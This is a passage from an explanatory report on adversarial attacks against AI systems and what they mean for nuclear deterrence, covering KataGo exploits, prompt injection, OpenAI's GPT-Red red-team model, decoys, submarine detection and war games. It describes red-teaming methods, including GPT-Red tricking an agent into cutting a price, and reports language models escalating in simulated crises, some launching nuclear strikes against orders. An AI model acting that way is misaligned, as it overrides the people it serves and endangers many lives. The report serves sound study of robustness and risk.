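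Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to test three defences. They attacked newer versions of KataGo, which had practised on ring positions for longer. They also ran nine rounds of attack and repair, in which they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. Finally, they built a Go program around a transformer, a different kind of neural network, because KataGo's kind mainly detects local patterns and might overlook a ring that spans the board. New attackers beat all of the defended programs:

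| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo after a year of practice on rings | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
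| The same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first row shows 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of the computing used to train KataGo. The 467% in the last row is so high because the transformer program had received little training. Attacking it took about as much computing as the original attack.

After nine rounds of hardening, KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker that had never seen the intermediate versions won 81% of games when the hardened KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. In ordinary games at 4,096 positions per move, however, the original KataGo beat the hardened one 66% of the time. Finding new attacks used 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

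Nearly all the successful attacks used some version of the ring. In the exception, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then kept it from capturing stones in return. A beginner can learn to beat the ring attack by capturing the small group inside the ring, but KataGo didn't learn that general lesson despite training on many examples. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against copies of itself never meets an opponent that exploits what they all overlook. A military staff that rehearses only against its own officers could have the same problem.

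### Improvements since 2024

A network with a different design can better resist the known attack. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined transformer layers with conventional ones and tested the resulting network in 720 games that began with a ring already on the board. It lost 24% of games to the original attacker, compared with 70% for a conventional network of the same depth. They did not train a new attacker against it, a test that the earlier defences had failed. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, training to fix particular blind spots was still under way in 2025.

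The largest effort has been on language models. A common attack is prompt injection, which plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to act as a red team, meaning people or software that attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. The model, also called GPT-Red, practised against many models that were learning to resist it, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the later stages of training a commercial model. It found more successful attacks than human specialists did on the same tasks.

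OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in a type of exercise not used in the training, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. None of the attacks that people had written for a 2025 contest still worked. But on the hardest attacks and on unfamiliar kinds of task, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over half to 89% of attempts. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

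This improvement weakens any claim that learning systems cannot be made safer against an opponent. The test was also harder than replaying old attacks, because GPT-Red could revise its attacks in response to the results. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, whereas in Go the decisive failures came when researchers trained a new attacker against the finished defence.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences against prompt injection, finds that the strongest ones restrict which sources a model may use for the details of an action, instead of trying to recognise malicious text, which an attacker can keep rewording until a detector misses it.

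Thresholds have a similar weakness. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and defending a humanoid robot. After the defence began rejecting reports of impossibly fast movement, the attackers sent the robot false reports of progress that stayed just under the limit. Under attack, the robot reached its goal in 10 of 40 runs without a defence (25%) and 25 of 120 runs with one (21%). With a defence, it succeeded in 11 of the 90 runs under attacks that had stopped the undefended robot, but failed in 16 of the 30 runs under attacks that the undefended robot had withstood. With so few runs, the overall fall could be chance, but the defences plainly did not solve the problem.

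### The Marines and the cardboard box

An attacker may not need a computer to fool an AI system. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes US Marines testing a robot built to detect approaching people, part of the Squad X programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and walked disguised in its branches. Business Insider quotes Scharre as writing that the software detected none of them, because it had been trained only on people walking. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that they worked out how to evade it in a day.

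The story is well known but not well documented. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* reproduces the passage, which relies on the recollections of someone called Phil. He is probably Phil Root, an army officer whom DARPA (2018) names as the programme's manager, which would have put him in a good position to know. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) confirms that the programme held field tests with Marines, but Business Insider could not establish when the trial took place. One anecdote about eight people gives no usable failure rate, and current software might well detect someone walking while disguised as a tree. The story still illustrates the same kind of failure as the Go results, since a person watching the scene would not have been fooled.

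### The attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked the bases of Russian long-range bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. According to NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, Ukrainian agents smuggled small drones into Russia, assembled them in a secret workshop and hid them under the roofs of wooden containers. Russian lorry drivers who did not know what they were carrying took the containers to within 5 to 10 kilometres of the bases. The roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew out.

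Some of the bases were thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, and the 117 drones could fly little more than ten kilometres. Russian planners had apparently treated distance as protection, but it protected the bases only against attacks launched from outside the country. A NATO admiral compared the operation to the Trojan horse, so the idea was not hard to imagine. In its own account, *June 1, 2025*, Ukraine's security service (SSU) says the preparations took more than a year and a half. Even so, one of the five planned strikes failed. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the munitions meant for the Ukrainka base exploded on the way.

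Estimates of the damage differ widely. The Ukrainian service said it had hit 41 aircraft. It also said it had disabled 34% of the cruise-missile bombers at Russia's main bases, according to Kyiv Independent's *34% of Russian strategic Russian bombers at main airfields damaged*. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, could confirm from images and video that 12 bombers were destroyed or damaged, nearly 10% of the strike capacity of Russia's long-range aviation. National Security Journal's *11 Bombers Lost at One Base?* counts 15. Eight of OSW's 12 were Tu-95MS bombers, which have a nuclear role. Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* cites an uncertain estimate that Russia had 52 of these, so the eight were around 15% of that type. It found no evidence that Ukraine had destroyed any of Russia's newer Tu-160 bombers.

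AI's role is less certain. OSW says the drones had AI-based guidance, and TechUkraine's *Operation Pavutyna* (2025) repeats a report that their software was trained to recognise the bombers using retired aircraft in a Ukrainian museum. But Janes and NIDS describe the drones as a type that a pilot normally steers using an onboard camera. AI may have helped guide the drones to their targets, but the attack was a surprise because they were launched from lorries.

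Russian sources played down the damage, according to The War Zone's *What We Know About Ukraine’s Mass Drone Assault On Russian Bombers*. Russia's doctrine allows nuclear use if an attack on important military sites would disrupt its nuclear forces' ability to respond, but Russia answered this attack with conventional missiles and drones. It had lost a modest share of its bombers, and its land-based missiles and submarines were untouched, so its second-strike capability was never in doubt. A similar surprise against a state with a few dozen weapons at two or three bases could be far more dangerous.

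### AI as the searcher

AI can also search for weaknesses in software and in the mathematics that protects communications. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST issued two standards, one for exchanging secret keys and one for digital signatures, based on lattice problems, which are mathematical problems meant to be too hard even for quantum computers. Signatures matter especially for military networks because a forged one could make a false order or report look genuine. Governments keep secret which nuclear systems depend on public standards.

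A faster attack on lattice problems could be a major theoretical advance without breaking either standard. Suppose someone found a quasi-polynomial method, whose work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than an exponential method's. For a problem of size 1,024, a typical exponential formula (2^n) gives 2^1,024 steps, while a typical quasi-polynomial one (n^(log₂ n)) gives 2^100, which is vastly fewer but still far too many to be practical.

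Attackers have so far had little need for mathematical breakthroughs. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Three weeks earlier, its head, Richard Horne, had warned that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

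This suggests that known but unrepaired weaknesses may matter more than unknown ones. Militaries can start by fixing these, which doesn't require predicting what an opponent will invent. But the agency's evidence comes from attacks that somebody noticed. Victims are less likely to detect an attack that uses an unknown flaw, and a state may be saving such flaws for a crisis.

The NCSC was also more worried in its next assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). On 1 December, it warned that progress in frontier AI had changed the risks for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The designers had planted no flaw in it, so the models had to find their own way in. This result is compatible with the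 November report, because the exercise measured what the best models can do, while the report described what attackers were doing with cheaper ones.

Defenders have the same tools. Horne said AI was helping companies find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. As in the search race described earlier, faster searching by both sides helps defenders most once few flaws remain. The number of fixes suggests that Linux has not reached that point.

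### What carries over to nuclear systems

The finding most applicable to military AI is that a system that performs well in ordinary conditions will not necessarily hold up against an opponent looking for its weaknesses. The Go program KataGo played far better than any human, yet it had a weakness that a beginner could learn to avoid. An excellent record in simulations would not rule out a similar weakness in a warning system.

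The win rates against KataGo do not predict how often attacks on a nuclear warning system would succeed. The attackers in Go could play as many games as they liked against a fixed copy of the program, and they learned the result of each one. An adversary could rarely test an attack on the real warning system and might not learn whether it had worked.

Suppose a deception works 5% of the time. An attacker who could try it 50 times without being noticed would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure instead has an even chance of alerting the defenders, who then block the method, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 10%, no matter how many attempts they plan. If the defenders notice only one failure in ten, it is about 34%. Noticing failed attempts can therefore protect a system even when its engineers don't know what the weakness is. But even a single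 attempt can matter. In the earlier crisis example, a 5% chance of an induced false alarm was enough to make most alarms false.

Attackers can also practise on a copy of their target. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After rehearsing in the simulation, GPT-Red tricked the real agent into cutting a price to 50 cents. A state could likewise rehearse on a rough copy of a rival's warning software, but it would not know how closely the copy matched. The original Go attacker won few of its games against unfamiliar programs, which suggests that small differences can spoil an attack.

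Military software may stay the same for years, which gives an opponent time to study it, as the attackers did with a fixed version of KataGo. Frequent updates would make that harder, but each one would need new testing.

Capturing the ring in Go wins the game, but an opponent who fooled the software in a nuclear crisis would still have to predict what people would do next. Officers might disbelieve a false alarm, or leaders might respond in a way that harmed the deceiver. Hiding something is simpler than raising a false alarm, because the deceiver only needs the other side to see nothing. A crew concealing a missile launcher could use the same kind of trick as the Marines under their box.

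## Can adaptation by an adversary also make nuclear forces safer?

A crew that hides a missile launcher from a rival's software is also an adaptive adversary, and its success makes a first strike less attractive. The vulnerability to adaptation that makes AI unreliable in a warning system can therefore also protect second-strike capability. How much protection it gives depends on whether those hiding launchers can keep up with those searching for them, and on what each side believes about that contest.

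### What a disarming strike requires

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, keep track of it, pass its location to a weapon and hit it before it drives away. If each step works 99% of the time, the attacker destroys the launcher about 95% of the time. Suppose the rival has 50 launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker's success against one does not depend on its success against the others. The attacker then has about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of destroying all 50, and on average 2.5 survive.

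| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A state with few launchers is much more exposed than one with many, even if it hides each of them equally well.

Horowitz points out that a mobile launcher can move while the attacker passes on its location and fires, so knowing where it is at one moment is not enough. A launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 5 kilometres after ten minutes, and doubling the delay quadruples the area it could be in. Geist and Lohn describe a RAND model in which covering such an area after a ten-minute flight would take three of the larger American submarine warheads or five of the smaller ones, so 50 launchers would take 150 or 250. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from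 nearby could be enough for each launcher, and at very short range even conventional weapons might work. The danger to launchers therefore depends on where the attacker bases its weapons as well as on how good its tracking software is. Geist and Lohn suggest agreements to keep such weapons at a distance, which inspectors could check without seeing any code.

An attacker might also hope to shoot down the missiles fired by forces that survive its first strike. If defences stopped 80% of the surviving warheads, the chance that none landed would rise from 8% to 61%. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that American defences would probably stop a single long-range missile but would do far worse against a barrage, especially one that included decoys. However, those defences would work best after a mostly successful first strike,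 because only a few missiles would be left to stop.

### The case that hiding is getting harder

In 2017, the political scientists Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology was undermining all the main ways of protecting nuclear weapons. States put missiles in hardened silos, hide them, or build so many that some will survive an attack. More accurate warheads threaten the silos and better sensors threaten the hidden missiles, while cuts since the Cold War have left fewer targets to destroy.

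The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the researchers' summary of their own work, reports evidence of improved accuracy. An American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, but about 90% by 2017. If those chances were independent, firing two warheads at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 silos intact in 1985 and only two by 2017. The owner could still launch the missiles before the warheads arrived, but would then face the dangers of launch on warning.

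Lieber and Press are more cautious about hidden forces. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States has since acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data faster, but Lieber and Press still call finding mobile forces a major challenge. Submarines give them a better historical example, because at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. A country hiding its forces can evidently fall behind for years. Winter-Levy explains that Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and that the Soviet Union may have been slow to adapt.

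AI could help searchers by examining data that analysts have no time to look at. It might also make the sensors and weapons cheaper. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming strikes have been unaffordable rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI did most of the design and engineering, an interceptor might cost only $100,000, and the advantage would shift to the defender. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would let the leading country build satellites, interceptors and underwater drones faster than its rival could respond.

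This forecast is about costs. It does not show that the resulting system would find everything, and a rival would also change what the system had to find.

### How a hider can mislead the search

Edward Geist, one of the two researchers behind the RAND study, developed the opposing argument in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which Lin (2025) reviewed in an article of the same title. Geist argues that more data will not give commanders a complete and reliable view of a battlefield, because some of it may be wrong or deliberately deceptive. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory about their reliability, and more reports of equally doubtful quality cannot supply one.

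Geist also argues that putting all the data together may take too much computing. Suppose ten lorries drive into a tunnel and later drive out. There are about 3.6 million ways to match those that went in with those that came out. A tracker can usually rule out most matches from a vehicle's speed, direction or appearance. But if the crews have made the lorries look and move alike, the data may not show which one carries a missile, in which case a faster computer would not help.

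The argument about deception is stronger than the one about computing, since it would apply even with unlimited computing power. As Lin explains, the computing results concern the hardest possible cases, and a commander may never face one. A program might also find a good approximate answer quickly. The results also generally rest on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. Winter-Levy agrees with much of Geist's case but is not sure that the computing argument goes as far as Geist suggests.

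Geist expects AI to help the hider more than the searcher. Karadeniz (2025), in another review called *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. A hider could also mislead a model while it was still learning. Geist and Lohn mention an adversary that deliberately sets false precedents. For example, a missile force could follow regular routes during years of peacetime exercises, so that a rival's software learned to predict them, and then use different routes in a crisis.

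Simpler methods may be enough. Lalwani mentions netting over roads, decoy vehicles and short moves at night or under cloud. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a 2023 seminar by MacDonald, argued that earlier research had underestimated how hard mobile launchers are to track because it assumed that crews would operate them poorly. MacDonald's doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, found that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat radar tracking from space, and concluded that such radar was unlikely to undermine the survival of mobile missiles.

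Suppose the state with 50 launchers adds 100 decoys. An attacker who cannot tell the decoys from the launchers would need 450 of the larger warheads in RAND's model instead of 150. If the attacker could target only 100 of the 150 vehicles, with the same 95% chance of destroying each, about 18 real launchers would survive on average. Software that recognised decoys would save warheads, but if it mistook even 2% of the real launchers for decoys, the chance of destroying all 50 would fall from 8% to about 3%.

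Decoys also weaken Pimpale's argument about cost. Even if AI cut the price of a weapon from $10 million to $1 million, an attacker who fired one at a $100,000 decoy would spend ten times what the hider spent. The hider would lose that advantage if better sensors could reliably pick out the decoys, and would then have to make them more realistic and expensive.

### Are the oceans becoming transparent?

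Submarines are the hardest targets. A strike that misses even one has failed badly, because a single missile submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and designers have made them very quiet. Nuclear-powered submarines have sometimes collided because neither crew detected the other.

The size of the search area helps the United States most. Stefanick (2025) writes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that US submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. If an underwater drone could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away, an invented and probably generous figure, watching 40 million square kilometres would take about 500,000 drones. A searcher could instead follow submarines from port, but would have to follow every one without losing it.

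Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and have bases near American allies, so they stay close to home, where aircraft, ships and attack submarines can protect them. The United States also has fewer submarines to search for them. Its Atlantic and Pacific fleets had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022.

Stefanick argues that new sensors and underwater drones will probably protect missile submarines more than they threaten them. A navy can install and repair sensors in its own coastal waters much more easily than in a distant ocean near an enemy. A searcher also has to succeed at every stage of the search for as long as a crisis lasts, so the hider needs to disrupt only one stage with noise, jamming or decoys. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

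Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, similarly concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Of the technologies Sanchez examined, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, only AI that processes the sounds picked up by listening devices could improve detection, and only gradually.

Other researchers are less confident. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, warns in its full title that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". According to a 2025 article from City St George's, a university in London, networks of drones, satellite radar and magnetic sensors will leave submarines with fewer hiding places. Pimpale writes that satellites carrying lasers could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, but accepts that satellites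 would give only temporary sightings and that following a submarine would take underwater drones.

China is building a network of sensors from the seabed to space that challenges American and allied submarines, according to Graham and Singer in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*. In 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time during a joint exercise near Vladivostok. But an exercise between partners does not test the network against a submarine crew trying to defeat it. Sensors near China's coast could also help protect Chinese missile submarines.

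For now, the evidence that submarines can stay hidden is stronger than the evidence that new technologies will expose them. Sanchez's study directly compares these technologies, while the warnings mostly describe what they might do together. The forecasts of 20 years or more are least reliable if AI speeds up military research so much that one side gets new sensors before the other can respond.

### The three camps at RAND's workshops

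RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017 to consider how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. The first, at RAND's Santa Monica office, had 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers. The second, in San Francisco, had 19: seven from AI, five from national security, three from both fields and four from neither. The third, near Washington, had 15, including officials from the US Army, the Pentagon and the State Department. Participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could seriously weaken strategic stability but disagreed about how.

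Geist and Lohn sorted the views they heard into three camps. One, the Complacents, thought AI would make little difference because it would never have enough data to tell launchers from decoys or to interpret a nuclear crisis. Geist and Lohn suspected that this camp was underrepresented, since the AI specialists they heard from were probably more concerned about safety than most of their colleagues. Progress since 2017 has weakened the general claim that such tasks are too complicated for AI. The argument about decoys is stronger because it concerns what sensors can record.

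Alarmists feared that AI would make existing forces vulnerable, or that governments would trust it too much. They argued that a rival who thought a tracking system worked might strike first or build more weapons, even if it did not work.

Subversionists focused on an opponent's ability to trick the AI, which they thought could be either stabilizing or destabilizing. If a state knows how to fool the software used to find its missiles, it can be confident that enough of them will survive to retaliate, so it has less reason to fire early. But if a state thinks it can fool a rival's early-warning software, a first strike looks more promising. Geist and Lohn imagine an attacker that believes it has found a pattern of launches that a rival's AI would classify as harmless.

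Whether deception is stabilising depends on which system it fools, and a government cannot easily develop only the stabilising kind. A team that learns to disguise missile launchers also learns something about disguising preparations for an attack. Jamming or destroying a rival's satellites could protect a country's mobile missiles, but the rival might see it as the start of a first strike.

### What each side has to believe

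Deception deters a first strike only if the searcher doubts that it can find everything. It also calms a crisis only if the hider trusts its own hiding places. These beliefs can be wrong independently of each other:

| | Hider trusts its hiding places | Hider fears they have failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Searcher doubts its tracking** | Neither side gains by striking first | Hider may launch early against a strike that nobody intends |
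| **Searcher trusts its tracking** | Searcher may attack and meet retaliation it did not expect | Both sides feel pressed to strike first |

A state searching for its rival's missile launchers has little opportunity to correct a false belief about how many it can destroy. It can't rehearse a simultaneous strike on all of them, so it has to rely on simulations. Suppose those simulations show a 99.9% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, which leaves an average of 0.05 survivors. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival has a trick, missing from the simulations, that conceals half of its launchers. The average rises to about 2.5 survivors, the same as if the chance of destroying each launcher were only 95%, but the leader would still see 99.9% in the briefing. Horowitz worries that this kind of overconfidence could lead a government to take chances in a crisis.

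Whether 2.5 surviving warheads would deter a leader is partly a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think even a small surviving force deters, while American policy has long put more weight on limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who held the second view might accept odds that would deter a leader who held the first, so the same decoys would give less protection.

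The hider's fears can do harm even if the searcher never intends to attack. Geist and Lohn report that Russia once expected mobile missiles to keep its forces safe and planned to scrap its large silo-based ones, but later began investing in a new silo-based missile of this kind, Sarmat. They attribute this partly to fear that the United States could find the mobile launchers, and think this fear pushed Russia towards launching during an attack instead of waiting for it to end. The fear could have this effect even if American tracking did not work. Russia may also have had other motives, so the case supports the Alarmists' argument without proving it.

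A state hiding its launchers may also underestimate the danger. Lin argues that a state can test countermeasures on its own launchers, which it knows better than its rival does. But it has to guess how the rival's software works. In Go, attacks designed for one program mostly failed against others, and a camouflage pattern designed to fool one model might also fail against its replacement. Tunnels and realistic decoys are safer choices because they remove or confuse the information that any model would need.

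Such measures can also work even when a rival knows about them. An attacker who has seen a hundred convincing decoys has good reason to doubt a claim that every real launcher is in view. A secret flaw in the attacker's software might save the launchers in a war, but it cannot deter an attacker who doesn't know about it, and revealing it would let the attacker's engineers try to repair it. Deceptions that still work after the other side learns of them therefore do the most for stability.

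The searcher can also make progress in secret. A rival could see a huge new satellite network being built and start preparing for it, but a better program for analysing existing images might give no outward sign. Winter-Levy warns that such a program could leave the hider vulnerable for a time before it knew that anything had changed. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think that the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike. The two sides disagree largely about whether hiders would have time to respond.

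Even successful adaptation creates risks. Crews who drive their launchers faster will have more accidents. A government that fears losing its command posts may let lower-ranking officers launch without an order from the leadership. Crews who use their radios less are harder to find, but also harder to reach with an order to stop.

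## What do war games and simulations with language models show?

The effect of a hidden weakness in a crisis depends on how leaders respond when they learn of it, whether it is in their own forces or a rival's. No real nuclear crisis has tested this with modern AI, so researchers put people into invented crises and record their choices, and more recently they have also had language models play the leaders. The clearer warning comes from the games with people, in which players took their biggest risks when they thought they had found a rival's weakness. The language-model studies have produced far more data, but their results depend heavily on the rules of each game.

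### Secret access to a rival's nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a game with 580 players in 115 teams, held at universities, military colleges and other sites in several countries. Just over half of the players were senior professionals, and 71% were American.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and takes over the region. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. For each scenario, teams chose from 16 actions and wrote a plan in their own words. No opponent responded to their moves, so every team faced the same situation.

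The researchers varied only what teams learned about hacking. Some teams had secret access to the neighbour's nuclear command system (NC3), which gave them a high probability of stopping the neighbour from launching. Others learned that the neighbour had such access to theirs. Some teams had both the access and the weakness, and some had neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Attacked the rival's NC3 by hacking, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
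|---|---|---|---|
| Access only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Access and a weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | Just over 30% of all teams without access | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Just over 30% of all teams without access | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did (nine or ten teams), and all of them had secret access. If half of the teams had access and it made no difference, the chance that every team that used nuclear weapons had it would be at most about one in 500. The gap between 21% and 11% comes from only a few teams and could easily be due to chance.

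In the game, teams that had only a weakness in their own NC3 mostly reported that it made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Much earlier writing had predicted that fear for its own NC3 would drive a state to fire first. Teams with access to the rival's NC3 became less cautious. In the second scenario, 39 of the 43 teams that planned counterforce attacks included hacking the rival's NC3 in their plans. Players often described hacking as less escalatory than an air strike because it was covert.

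However, some teams with a weakness planned to let lower-ranking commanders or automated systems launch nuclear weapons. One told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against any successful attack on its NC3. Most teams with access chose that kind of attack, so a real crisis between two such states could lead to nuclear use after an attack that one of them considered mild.

Schneider and colleagues attribute the risk-taking to overconfidence. That is hard to establish for teams with access to the neighbour's NC3, because they had been told that the hacking tool would probably work. The researchers accept that such a powerful tool is unlikely to exist unless a state's NC3 is highly centralised, and say they deliberately chose an extreme case. The better evidence for overconfidence is that nearly a third of the teams without access planned a hacking attack, even though they had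 been told they had no access.

The game did not settle the wider debate about when hacking makes nuclear war more likely. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) still finds contradictory assumptions throughout the research on this question.

### Advice that players did not trust

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organisation, ran a smaller exercise about AI itself. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes how players acted as national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. The designers introduced AI in stages, starting with individual functions. They then added software that combined the data from those functions and fed it to a program that advised leaders. The last round added targeting. Between stages, players dealt with an adversary that was adopting similar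 AI, and with attacks on the advice program.

Players became most worried about data poisoning when they had to rely on a single system that combined many sources. Some suggested going back to the last dataset they trusted, but asked whether this was technically feasible. Players expressed more confidence in human sources than in machines, although several cautioned that people tend to overrate reports from human sources.

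Distrusting a system did not fully protect officials, because an attacker who damaged its credibility could lead them to ignore it when it was right, and they might still believe it when it was wrong. Some players wanted to keep the software running during the crisis to measure its accuracy, without acting on its advice. They readily accepted a tool for limiting casualties but argued over one that estimated the risk of escalation.

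This exercise produced a discussion, with no comparison group or measured error rate. AI researchers were also present, and Wehsener and colleagues think the results would probably have been very different without them. The policy specialists distrusted the fictional systems but could not tell which were technically realistic. Their caution in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about today's officers, many of whom use AI in their daily work.

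*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes an earlier game in which players in a conventional conflict gave their weapons more autonomy to signal resolve. The speed of those weapons then led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers also expected machines to be worse than people at recognising human signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. The game shows that leaders might accept a loss of control because it makes a threat more convincing, although a single game cannot establish how often this would happen.

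### The first simulations with language models

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and an early version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight countries for 14 days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern. The early version of GPT-4 escalated most.

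These models are now obsolete, but the pattern continued for a time in newer ones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe similar results from a 2025 study of 12 later models. Some of them launched nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether ordinary users could reduce such escalation. They repeated the earlier game's neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be especially hard to restrain. Some versions lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Others added fewer than 50 words to an 1,800-word prompt. They ran each version ten times.

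| Version of the game | Average escalation score per country | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | None |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added advice from research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Added instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Added instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

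Making the model write down its own ideas for de-escalation reduced escalation the most, while telling it what researchers know about escalation had little effect. In the original version, the eight countries took about six nuclear actions in total over the ten runs. With the de-escalation instruction they took none, but with only ten runs, the true rate of nuclear use could still be as high as about a quarter of runs.

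Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since simple changes to wording and settings work so well. Their evidence shows only that these changes can make one weak model less aggressive in one scenario. It does not show that the less aggressive advice was better, because the game did not measure whether countries achieved their aims. This sensitivity is also a risk, because if 50 words can make a model less aggressive, an opponent who could insert other words into its files might be able to make it more aggressive.

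### Newer models in a nuclear crisis

The most detailed simulation is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played games in which each side led one of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Developers have since replaced all three models.

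In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. To simulate accidents, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing any nuclear threat or strike with a more extreme move, and the opponent would not know that it was unintended.

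At least one side crossed the threshold for limited nuclear use in 95% of games.

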